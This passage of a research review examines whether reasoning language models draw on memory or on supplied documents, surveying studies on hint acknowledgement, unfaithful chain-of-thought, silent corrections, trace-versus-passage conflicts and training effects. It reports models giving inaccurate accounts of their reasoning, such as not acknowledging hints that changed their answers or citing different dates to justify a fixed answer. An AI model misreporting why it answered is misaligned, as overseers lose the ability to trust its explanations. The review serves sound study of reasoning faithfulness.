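Some of the cues resemble memory more closely because they present an answer as the model's own. Chua and Evans inserted an answer into the model's side of the conversation and asked it to reconsider. The three reasoning models acknowledged its influence between 0% and 10% of the time. One of Young's hints was a claim that the model had chosen a particular option in an earlier conversation. The models acknowledged this hint in 35.5% of the cases where it changed their answer, the lowest rate for any of his written hints.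 A false record of an earlier answer is not a fact from training, but these results give little reason to expect models to be especially open about what they contribute themselves.

### The same facts for opposite answers

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested memory against documents more directly by giving eight models false documents about 200 facts. For the less-known facts, it compared two situations. In one, the model received the document after it had already answered. In the other, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document in one situation and resisted it in the other.

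The reasoning was almost as similar between opposite answers as between matching ones. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured the similarity of the remaining text, on a scale where unrelated questions scored about 0.14. Pairs with opposite answers scored 0.784, and pairs with the same answer scored 0.817. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked twice what Tsutomu Seki did for a living, after a document called him a politician. Both times it recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, but it accepted the document once and rejected it once.

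Remembered facts in a trace therefore don't show whether the answer was based on memory. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. For the three reasoning models, the hidden traces differed somewhat more between opposite answers than the reasoning shown to the user did, but most of that gap came from Gemini, and the samples were small.

The study also used a program to find reasoning that presented a document's false claim as the model's own knowledge, by searching for phrases such as "I know" near the claim. Among responses that followed the document, it flagged 3.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. About 40% of the flags were false alarms, so the true rates are lower. In one case, a document had described "Load" as a platform game, and Llama stated that such a video game existed. With reasoning turned on, the flagged rate fell from 4.9%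 to 4.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5.6% to 4.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These changes are too small to mean much given so many false alarms. The Falk example shows the reverse error, in which the model attributes something it remembered to a document.

The facts a model recalls can change to suit its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of reversed questions without giving them any documents, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both questions and cited different release dates for the same film to justify it. By a strict criterion, this happened in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The researchers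 acknowledge that a change in wording may lead a model to recall different facts. Either way, a date that appears in a trace just before the answer isn't necessarily the reason for the answer.

### What reaches the reader

Reasoning traces influence answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace giving a plausible reason to leave out an obvious choice. Qwen3-8B included the obvious choice in 99.6% of its lists before the insertion and in 13.9% after it. When the researchers asked why the name was missing, Qwen3-8B cited the inserted reason 14.2% of the time and Qwen3-235B cited it 70.9% of the time. The insertions were decisions rather than facts, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's later account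 of where a claim came from.

The answer can also differ from the trace without explanation. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction, and saw it mainly after they inserted flawed reasoning. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that when DeepSeek-R1 makes ASCII art, it often labels a drawing in its trace as final and then gives the user a different one.

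A model's answer can omit much of what appears in its reasoning trace. By a rough keyword count, Young's models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For Qwen3.5-27B the figures were 99.3% and 79.9%, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b they were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but part of the gap may simply arise because the prompt asked the models to select one option, which gave them little reason to explain their choice. Where a provider shows a summary instead of the trace, Li and colleagues point out that the summary could drop hedges and second thoughts, though they did not test this. For example, a summary might leave out a remark that the page doesn't mention the architect.

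Li and colleagues also found that access to a trace may add less than it seems to. In one of their experiments, a monitor could tell which answers a hint had changed, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. In the Velmark Bridge example, a reader with the page and the answer can see without the trace that nothing on the page supports Falk's name. If the page did name her, the trace might help show whether the model had read the name or remembered it, but the words "according to the page" would not prove that the model had read it there.

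## Real and invented documents: does reasoning reduce the pull of memory?

When a model answers a question about a famous subject, its memory and the document usually agree, so the answer doesn't reveal which one it used. Researchers can find out by changing the document. Early entity-swap tests altered one name at a time. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates throughout.

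They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects and prepared 12 questions about each, 1,200 in total. They then made ten versions of each document with invented people, places, organisations, figures and dates, keeping the surrounding wording and the steps needed to reach an answer the same. A lower score on the invented versions should therefore come from the unfamiliar content, not from harder questions.

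Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names, and the team checked Wikipedia and the web to confirm that they did not exist. A program chose the numbers and dates under rules written for each document. For example, if the original reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in order, and historical figures could not have impossible lifespans, such as 800 years. Claude also drafted the questions and answers, and human annotators had to change almost half of them.

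### Questions about Apollo

One of the documents describes the Apollo programme. Tighidet and colleagues sort their questions by what should happen to the answer when the details change. Some made-up questions about Apollo show the difference:

- A variant question has an answer that changes with the document. Asked for the year of the first crewed landing, a model should answer 1969 from the real document and, say, 1974 from an invented version.
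- An invariant question keeps its answer. If the question is whether the first crewed flight came before the first landing, the answer is yes in every version, because the rules preserve the order of events.
- A refusal question asks for something the document doesn't contain, such as the company that built the lunar lander. The model may remember that it was Grumman, but the correct response is "Cannot be determined".

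"Who designed the Velmark Bridge?" is also a refusal question, because the page doesn't name the architect. When the question is about an invented version of Apollo, the model has no company to remember, so any answer other than a refusal must be a guess or a misreading.

Of the 1,200 questions, 300 only require finding a stated fact, and the other 900 require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference. The models were prompted to use only the document and to reply with one line containing the shortest answer, without any working.

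### Accuracy with and without a reasoning trace

All nine models in the study did worse on the invented documents when a reasoning question had a variant answer, with drops of 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Among them, Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes a reasoning trace, can be compared with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which does not.

On the 900 reasoning questions, Think scored 15.00 points higher than Instruct with real documents and 12.62 points higher with invented ones. The gap between Think's scores on real and invented documents was therefore 2.38 points larger than Instruct's. On this measure, reasoning made the model more accurate but did not make it less dependent on familiar material.

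The 2.38-point result varies across the groups of questions. The table gives the change in accuracy from real to invented documents in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last row is a simple average because each group has 300 questions.

| Reasoning questions | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | −8.1 (−12.4 to −3.8) | −7.8 (−12.6 to −2.9) |
| Invariant | −3.2 (−7.7 to +1.4) | −6.0 (−10.1 to −2.1) |
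| Refusal | −5.5 (−9.1 to −1.9) | +4.2 (+0.8 to +7.6) |
| Average | −5.6 | −3.2 |

The two models lost about the same on variant questions, and Think lost less on invariant ones. Think's larger gap comes entirely from the refusal questions. On questions that the document answers, Think dropped by about 5.7 points on average, compared with 6.9 for Instruct.

### When the document is silent

A model that fills gaps from memory should refuse less often with real documents, where it has something to remember, than with invented ones. Instruct fits this pattern, since it correctly refused 4.2 points more often with invented documents, but Think correctly refused 5.5 points less often with them. Think's larger overall gap is therefore not a sign that it answered from memory when the document lacked the answer.

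It is unclear why Think refused less often with invented documents. Its biggest drop, 10.8 points, was on refusal questions about dates. Perhaps the unfamiliar names made it harder for the model to detect that a date belonged to a different event, so it calculated an answer from the wrong date. The scores alone can't confirm this guess.

The scores also don't rule out that Think sometimes filled gaps from memory. A model would have the same change of −5.5 points if it wrongly answered 10% of the refusal questions about real documents, always from memory, and 15.5% of those about invented documents, always through faulty inference. To count answers from memory, someone would have to read the wrong answers to the refusal questions about real documents and check how many are true in the real world.

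The other seven models show no clear pattern. Their changes on the same questions ranged from −2.7 to +2.3 points, and only the largest change, for Gemma-4-26B, was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tighidet and colleagues take the refusal results as a hint that models answer from memory more often when the subject is real, but the hint is weak because five of the nine models changed in the opposite direction on the reasoning questions.

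### More reasoning in the same model

The study also varied how much one model reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has three effort settings, which change the length of its reasoning without changing its weights. These scores cover all 1,200 questions:

| Reasoning effort | Real documents | Invented documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 points |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 points |
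| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 points |

Medium effort gave the best accuracy on both real and invented documents. Accuracy was significantly higher on real documents at every setting, and the size of this gap did not differ significantly between any two settings. More reasoning therefore did not remove the advantage of familiar content, and the apparent increase in the gap from low to medium effort could be due to chance. The experiment has no condition with reasoning off, because the model writes a reasoning trace even at low effort.

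### Wrong answers that repeat the remembered fact

A model that relied on memory when reading an invented Apollo document might answer 1969 instead of 1974. To measure how often this happened, Tighidet and colleagues checked whether each wrong answer to a variant question about an invented document matched the answer from the real document.

On the reasoning questions, the remembered fact replaced the document's answer in 1.0% of Think's 994 wrong answers and 2.5% of Instruct's 1,634. Taken as simple shares, these are about 10 and 41 answers. Each model gave 3,000 answers in this part of the test, so this happened in roughly 0.3% of all Think's answers and 1.4% of Instruct's.

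These counts are rough because the published rates are probably not simple shares of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a rate of 1.0% on the fact-finding questions, but 1.0% of its 41 wrong answers is less than half an answer. In a related test, the researchers calculated the share for each question and then averaged across questions, counting a question without wrong answers as zero. If they did the same here, the true count could be from 3 to 29 for Think and from 8 to 76 for Instruct. Either way, copying was rare for both models, and the published rate is lower for the model that reasons.

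Invented names may make copying unlikely, since little in a question about an unknown space programme would link it to 1969. The researchers also tested documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate rose to 1.95% for Think and 3.03% for Instruct, and it was 2.84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with the real names, few wrong answers repeated the remembered fact.

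With real documents, the remembered answer and the document's answer are normally the same, so the test can't detect copying from memory. Some of the correct answers on real documents may have come from memory, which could raise that score and widen the gap.

As with HotpotQA, the answers are too short to include other facts that a model recalls in its trace. *MemoReason* therefore shows how often a model replaces the requested fact with a remembered one, but not how often it adds other remembered facts to its answer.

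### How familiar names can help without copying

In one example from the paper, the question asks how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, an invented country, and the founding of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council. The document dates these events to 1938 and 1949. Think found both dates in its trace, subtracted them and answered 11, while Instruct answered 9.

The passage appears to be a rewritten history of France. In the real history, the liberation came in 1944 and the Fifth Republic in 1958, so an answer copied from memory would have been 14. Instruct's answer of 9 matches neither the document nor the real history, so the model seems to have made an ordinary mistake while working with unfamiliar material.

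Familiar material may prevent such mistakes in several ways. A model that already connects "Apollo 11" with Armstrong and the Moon could find the right sentence more easily or avoid confusing two missions. It could also check a calculation against a remembered date. In both cases, the answer still comes from the document. Tighidet and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, but some models did worse on the invariant questions even though the correct answer had not changed, which supports the general idea.

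Further tests on 400 invariant questions, including the fact-finding ones, suggest that models differ in what they rely on. Instruct lost 3.78 points when only the names changed, but showed no detectable loss when only the numbers and dates changed. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.45 points when only the numbers and dates changed, but showed no detectable loss when only the names changed. Think showed no detectable loss from either change alone.

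If familiarity simply reflected how often a name appeared in training, documents with names that appeared often should show the largest gaps. The researchers tested this for Think using counts from its training data and found no clear relationship (the correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero). However, they averaged the counts over all the names in a document, which could hide the effect of one important name.

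### Why two Olmo models are a weaker test than one switch

The Olmo comparison has a weakness that more questions would not fix. Think and Instruct were trained separately, so one may follow the output format better or have learned to refuse in different cases. The refusal questions, which account for the whole difference in the gap, are especially sensitive to such differences.

Because the prompt included an instruction not to write out any working, Instruct had to answer directly, while Think could still work through the problem in its trace. Think's 15-point advantage therefore combines the effects of different training and of writing down intermediate steps. Instruct might have scored closer to Think if the prompt had allowed it to write out its reasoning.

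A model whose reasoning can be switched on and off avoids most of these problems because its weights are the same in both modes. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the switch works in Qwen3. With reasoning on, the model writes a trace between two markers before it responds. The software turns reasoning off by inserting an empty trace at the start of the response, and the model then writes its answer after it.

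Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3's largest models learned the two modes from a mixture of examples with and without traces, and the smaller ones learned them from the largest. The empty trace may therefore also trigger behavior the model learned for short answers, such as how readily it declines to answer. But this is a much smaller problem than comparing models with different weights.

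In his study of models that changed their answers, Jeripity Venkata tested conflicts between memory and documents by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off. The small changes he found concern how a response describes the source of a claim, not how often the model followed the document.

### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 with false and irrelevant passages

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compares another pair of separately trained models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, on passages that contradict memory. For each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote one passage supporting a wrong answer and one unrelated to the question. Both models then answered the question with each passage.

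| Passage | Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Response contains the passage's answer | 70% | 69% |
| False | Response contains the passage's answer | 78% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | Model declines to answer | 94% | 93% |

With 100 questions, a one-point difference is a single question. The two models performed similarly on all three measures, so this test gives no evidence that R1 relies on remembered claims more or less than V3 does. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

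In one of R1's traces, a remembered fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. The question was where to cross the Arctic Circle in Norway, and the false passage gave Oslo as the answer. R1 wrote in its trace that Oslo is much too far south and that the real crossing is near the Saltfjellet mountains. It then concluded that the question was about the passage and answered "Oslo".

A response counted as following the false passage if it contained the passage's answer anywhere, so the 78% doesn't show how many responses also contained remembered facts. If R1 had answered "Oslo" and added that the real crossing is near Saltfjellet, the response would still have counted.

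The irrelevant passages are more like the Velmark Bridge case. R1's responses, including the reasoning, averaged about 1,311 tokens with these passages, compared with 199 for correct passages and 219 for false ones. *IRB* (2026), which presents a method for generating factual tests automatically, similarly found that models reason less when they have retrieved documents to rely on. R1 could have recalled many facts in its long traces, but it declined to answer 94% of the time. Despite its longer reasoning, R1 did not answer from memory more often than V3.

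R1 did occasionally answer. In one case, its trace correctly identified the passage as irrelevant, and the model then gave a true answer that the passage did not support. At most six of R1's 100 responses could have been of this kind, compared with at most seven for V3.

Tests do not always reward declining to answer. *IRB* reports that reasoning models were more reliable than others in a setting it calls Resilience, and interprets this as resistance to noise in the documents. Irrelevant documents even helped with some questions built on a false assumption, because the models ignored the documents and recognized the error from memory. Such a correction may be true but unsupported by the documents.

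### How instructions decide which source wins

R1 chose Oslo because it took the question to be about the passage. In other experiments too, how a model interprets its task affects its answer more than the strength of its memory does. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed a false statement when told to use only the document, but they differed widely when told to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 still followed 6.1% of the false statements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

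Whether a fact was well known made a difference only under the second instruction, where Llama followed the document for 55.9% of obscure facts and 27.3% of well-known ones. Under the first instruction, the models followed the document so consistently that no such difference could appear.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that models follow such instructions less reliably. They first established what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

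The same conflicts then appeared in five tasks. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, combine both sources, or answer from two passages that disagree, as in retrieval-augmented generation. In the last two tasks, a good answer reports both views.

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference to copying, but in the other tasks GPT-5.2 drew on each source even when told to use only the other. When it had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its belief. When it had to answer only from memory, a plausible contradiction in the passage lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, and an implausible one lowered it to 71.8%.

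The two studies' results seem hard to reconcile, since Jeripity Venkata's models followed the document almost perfectly when told to, but differences between the tests may explain this. Jeripity Venkata used one-sentence documents that directly answered the question, and the models replied freely. Sun and colleagues used full passages, some of them absurd, and had the model choose from four options, which could have prompted it to recall the answer it had memorized. Real search results look more like passages than one-sentence answers, so Sun and colleagues' results, in which the model followed the document less closely, may be closer to what users get.

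The models had to write an explanation before choosing an option in every task except copying, and the 31-point drop happened despite this. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), models reasoned step by step about premises that either fitted or contradicted what they knew, with instructions to ignore whether the premises were true. They averaged 72% when the premises fitted and 58% when they did not. Memory clearly still influenced the answers when models wrote out their reasoning, but neither study includes a comparison without written reasoning, so the reasoning could have either reduced or increased that influence.

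Sun and colleagues also warn that memory can affect grading. A deliberately absurd passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for a toothache, and a model's answer repeated the advice. GPT-4o was supposed to judge whether the answer matched the reference, but rejected it as dangerous and incorrect. Across 50 examples, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with a human was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between humans. A judge with this tendency might also accept a true claim that the source doesn't contain, which a test of support should catch. *MemoReason* is less vulnerable because its answers are short and its judge had a reference answer. The judge agreed with a human annotator on all 200 examples checked.

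### Training on reasoning traces

The Olmo and DeepSeek results show no sign that the reasoning models put more remembered facts in their answers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, report a result in the other direction. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer questions about scientific papers, then changed the answer-determining fact in each paper. For the questions each model had answered correctly from the original paper, they counted how often it kept its old answer after the change.

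The researchers compared the untrained model with models trained in three ways. The first method used only the answers. The second trained the model to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces. In the third, on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own responses, and training moved its predictions towards those of the larger model.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, changed paper | Kept old answer | Refused when evidence removed | Claims supported |
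|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |

Each kind of training made the model more accurate on the original papers but less responsive to the papers' content. A test that used only the original papers would have shown steady progress. Training on answers and training on traces used the same questions and the same amount of text, and comparing them is most relevant to reasoning. The model trained on traces kept its old answer 5.9 points more often than the one trained on answers, and the share of its claims that the paper supported was 3.3 points lower.

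Memory seems to be part of the cause. The researchers measured how strongly the untrained model preferred the original answer when it had not seen the paper. On-policy distillation increased the rate of kept answers by about 5 points for the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest, and by about 20 points for the quarter where it was strongest.

The refusal results are consistent with this. After the researchers deleted the necessary evidence, the untrained model correctly refused 22.0% of the time, and the model trained on traces 16.0%. A model that answers without evidence may be guessing rather than remembering, so the difference doesn't directly measure remembered claims. Still, a user would want training to make a model that cites its sources refuse more often when the evidence is missing.

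These figures compare training methods, not reasoning on with reasoning off, and the main ones come from one small model and one set of questions. The rates of kept answers also cover slightly different questions for each model, because each initially answered a different set correctly. The Olmo result does not necessarily conflict with these figures, because Think and Instruct differ in all of their later training, which may have strengthened or weakened either model's attention to documents.

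On-policy distillation worked considerably better when Xu and colleagues showed the larger model the exact passage that determined the answer. The small model then kept its old answer only 14.8% of the time, less often than before any training. Its accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6%, and the papers supported 76.0% of its claims.

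## A wrong conclusion in the reasoning against correct documents

The same documents normally shape both the reasoning trace and the answer, so it is hard to count how often a claim in the trace carries over into the answer. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, avoided this problem by changing the documents after the model had finished reasoning, so that the trace supported one answer and the documents another.

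### Swapping the passage after the reasoning

One of their HotpotQA questions turns on where the comedian Jimmy Fallon was born. The researchers kept the original passage and made a second version that gave a different birthplace. The model reasoned about each version separately, which produced two traces with different conclusions. It then had to give a final answer for every combination of passage and trace:

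| Passage in view | Trace from the original passage | Trace from the edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Both support the real birthplace | The trace supports the false birthplace |
| Edited | The trace supports the real birthplace | Both support the false birthplace |

In the two mixed combinations, an answer that matches only the passage counts as evidence-following, and one that matches only the trace counts as trace-following. The other two combinations show how accurate the model is when the passage and the trace agree.

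To make the edited versions, the researchers had Gemma 3, an older Google model, propose a false answer of the same type as the real one, then replaced the real answer with it throughout the supporting paragraphs. They kept a pair of versions only if Gemma 3 could find the intended answer in each, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. Each tested model then wrote a trace for each version, and the researchers dropped a pair if either trace omitted its version's answer or mentioned the other version's. This left 382 to 642 HotpotQA pairs and 281 to 364 MuSiQue pairs, depending on the model.

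### Continuing the trace or making a separate call

The researchers asked for the final answer in two ways. In the first, continuation, the prompt contains the question and the current passage, and the stored trace is placed where the model's own reasoning would go. The model then writes a short answer, as it would after reasoning normally. In the second, a separate call, the model receives a new request with reasoning off, and the user's message contains the question, the trace and the passage, in that order. A product might work this way if one step analyses the documents and another writes the answer.

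When the trace contained the false birthplace and the model could see the original passage, Gemma4-E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, repeated the false birthplace if it continued the trace but gave the real one in a separate call. The same difference appeared across the mixed combinations. The table gives evidence-following rates. For the last two columns, the researchers either added distractors (paragraphs that don't help with the question) or put the passage before the trace.

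| Model and dataset | Continuation | Separate call | Separate call with distractors | Separate call, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 45.5% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 52.7% | 22.9% |
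| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 25.3% | 13.5% |

In continuation, these models repeated the trace's conclusion in 69% to 83% of the conflicts. Larger models did only a little better. On the HotpotQA pairs shared by all four sizes of Qwen3, the 4B model followed the evidence in continuation 8.7% of the time, and the 32B model did so 21.4% of the time.

When the trace and passage agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on HotpotQA and by 10 to 19 points on MuSiQue. The loss was similar in continuation and in a separate call, so deleting the trace would not have revealed the difference between the two methods. A model can therefore benefit from a trace without following it when it contradicts the passage.

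Distractors made the separate call less effective in most cases, especially on MuSiQue. With distractors, Qwen3-14B followed the trace more often than the passage on both datasets. A real search usually returns some irrelevant pages, so the figures with distractors are probably closer to what a product would achieve.

The order of the inputs explains much of the gap for two of the models. In ordinary use, a reasoning model reads its documents first and writes its trace last. When the separate call also put the passage before the trace, evidence-following fell by 27 to 37 points for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, closing 60% to 91% of their gap to continuation. For gpt-oss-20b, the same change lowered evidence-following by 7 points on HotpotQA and 20 on MuSiQue, so its gap depends more on two other differences. Continuation places the trace in the model's own reasoning, and it keeps the original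 instruction to reason about the question. The researchers did not test these two differences separately.

Jeripity Venkata found that some models follow a document less often after they have given their own answer in an earlier turn. Here, telling the model that the trace was its own earlier reasoning instead raised evidence-following in the separate call by 3 to 8 points.

### When the documents in view lack the answer

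The Velmark Bridge page omits the architect rather than contradicting the trace. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, although their aim was to learn how well a useful trace keeps its value. They had the model write a trace from the paragraphs that contained the answer, then removed those paragraphs and asked for the final answer with only distractors in view.

When Qwen3-14B reasoned with the supporting paragraphs but had only distractors in view while answering by continuation, it got 52.5% of HotpotQA questions and 46.5% of MuSiQue questions right. When the supporting paragraphs remained, it got 56.0% and 48.3%. When it had only distractors during reasoning as well, it got 10.4% and 2.7%. Most of the correct answers in the first case therefore depended on the trace. The documents in view were not meant to support those answers, so they would normally count as true but unsupported.

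The separate call gave little protection here. Removing the supporting paragraphs lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on HotpotQA by 5.1 points in continuation and 7.4 in a separate call. On MuSiQue, the losses were 3.2 and 3.3 points. Qwen3's prompt called for a short answer and did not mention declining to answer, unlike the prompt in Xie and colleagues' test with irrelevant passages.

This behaviour is useful in a system that keeps notes from documents it can no longer show, but it means we can't rely on the final step to remove claims from a cited answer when the current sources don't support them. The test didn't require citations, so it doesn't measure how often the models would have attributed such a claim to one of the distractors.

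### What the answer takes from the trace

Most of the benefit of a trace came from its last line. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B had the complete set of documents, giving them only the last line instead of the whole trace lowered their scores by at most 2.0 percentage points. Removing only the last line lowered them by 2.9 to 8.5 points. This fits DeepSeek-R1's answer about the Arctic Circle, which left out the real crossing mentioned earlier in its trace. For short answers, a remembered fact in the middle of the trace may matter much less than one in its conclusion.

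An irrelevant reasoning trace could be worse than none. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HotpotQA was 53.1% with its own trace and 43.7% without a trace, but it fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the model a trace from another question. The model had the correct documents in all three cases.

They also took traces that had led to a correct answer and replaced the answer with the title of a distractor document. Across the four sizes of Qwen3, between 40% and 64% of the answers became wrong, and the models gave the planted title in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases. Rewording the trace without changing its names or numbers reduced accuracy far less. However, the planted titles came from the documents. A remembered name that appears nowhere in them might be easier for the model to reject, or harder to check.

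A wrong conclusion can become fixed before the reasoning trace ends. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added misleading sentences to medical questions. They took 40 traces in which a small DeepSeek-R1 model had adopted the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace at several points, moved the part before each cut to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish the trace 30 times from each point.

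The misleading sentence had been removed, so any remaining influence had to come from the partial trace. The wrong answer typically became at least 50% likely after about a third of the trace when the sentence had been a false medical claim, and after about 72% when it had been a bare assertion that a certain option was correct. However, the sample is small, and there was no comparison with ordinary traces, which also tend to settle on an answer as they go on.

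### How much memory adds

The wrong conclusions in the study by Li and colleagues came from edited passages, so the experiment shows how a claim in the trace survives but not how a remembered claim gets there. The two mixed combinations still give some idea of what memory adds. Any memory of the real birthplace supports the passage when the original passage is paired with a trace containing the false birthplace, and supports the trace when the edited passage is paired with a trace containing the real one.

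The table shows how often the models followed the trace on HotpotQA. It includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model that the researchers tested only with a separate call, on 149 pairs.

| Model and method | False trace, real passage | Real trace, edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, continuation | 61.7% | 77.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, separate call | 9.4% | 22.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B, continuation | 70.6% | 84.5% |
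| Gemma4-E4B, separate call | 11.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, continuation | 69.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, separate call | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separate call | 16.1% | 54.4% |

Every model followed the trace more often when it stated the real answer. In continuation, the increase was 6 to 15 points, but the models followed a false trace in more than 60% of cases, so a model can follow a conclusion that its memory doesn't support. In a separate call, memory could make a larger relative difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed a trace with the real answer more than three times as often as one with a false answer.

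Memory may not account for the whole increase. An edited passage can still hint at the original answer through a partial name or an unchanged detail, and the automatic checks could have missed this. Memory also favours the passage in one column and the trace in the other, so its effect on either column alone should be smaller than the difference between them.

If a model misremembers the architect and the page names the right one, its memory and its trace match each other and contradict the document. This case more closely resembles the second column, even though the trace there is true and the passage false. The model has no independent way to tell the two cases apart.

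These rates don't measure the share of remembered claims that would survive in ordinary use. Normally, the model has the documents while it reasons and may detect conflicts with its memory. In this experiment, it received the conflicting passage only after completing its trace. The traces were also short, averaging 68 tokens for Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA, and the researchers kept only those with a clearly stated answer. A longer trace might contain doubts or a correction. *MemoReason* found that models rarely replaced a changed document's facts with remembered ones when they had the document while reasoning.

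When the models in the study reasoned from distractors alone, up to 23% of their HotpotQA traces and 6% of their MuSiQue traces contained the correct answer. Some of these answers must have come from memory or guessing, but some HotpotQA questions name the possible answers, so 23% is too high as an estimate of how often remembered answers enter a trace.

### Rewriting the trace and checking it

Removing distractor documents helped most when it was done before the model began reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly with distractors present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed only for the final answer, and 47.0% when they were removed for the reasoning as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all six models in this comparison, on both datasets.

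The researchers then looked at questions that gpt-oss-20b had got wrong after reasoning from distractors alone. On HotpotQA, adding the correct paragraphs while keeping the old trace corrected 4.1% of these answers when the model gave its final answer as a continuation of the trace, and 32.4% when it answered in a separate call. Having the model write a new trace from the correct paragraphs corrected about half with either method.

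A system may not want to discard its earlier reasoning, so Li and colleagues tested two ways to correct it with Qwen3-14B. One added an instruction to check the old trace against the passage and to follow the passage if they disagreed. The other started a new round of reasoning and presented the old trace as notes that might be outdated or wrong. The results are for the mixed combinations on HotpotQA:

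| Method | Followed the trace | Followed the passage | Tokens, including the old trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2% | 14.1% | 76.8 |
| Instruction to verify | 73.6% | 12.9% | 77.0 |
| New reasoning | 4.4% | 86.6% | 145.4 |

The old notes did little harm in the new round, since the model had reached 90.2% when it first reasoned about the same passages. On MuSiQue, new reasoning followed the passage in 80.8% of conflicts.

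The model had almost no opportunity to act on the instruction to verify. The old trace took up about 68 of the 77 tokens, and the model had to answer immediately afterwards, without writing out a check. The result is therefore little evidence of how a model would respond if it could reason further after receiving such an instruction.

Further reasoning is sometimes not enough either, as a similar experiment with images shows. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about a picture, then replaced it with a similar one with a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own reasoning and let it continue. A large Qwen3-VL reasoning model got 34.1% of the questions right, compared with 88.8% when it saw only the new picture. When the user asked it to check in a new turn instead, its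 accuracy rose to 85.4%. Reasoning models lost more accuracy than their non-reasoning versions, although the two versions were trained separately.

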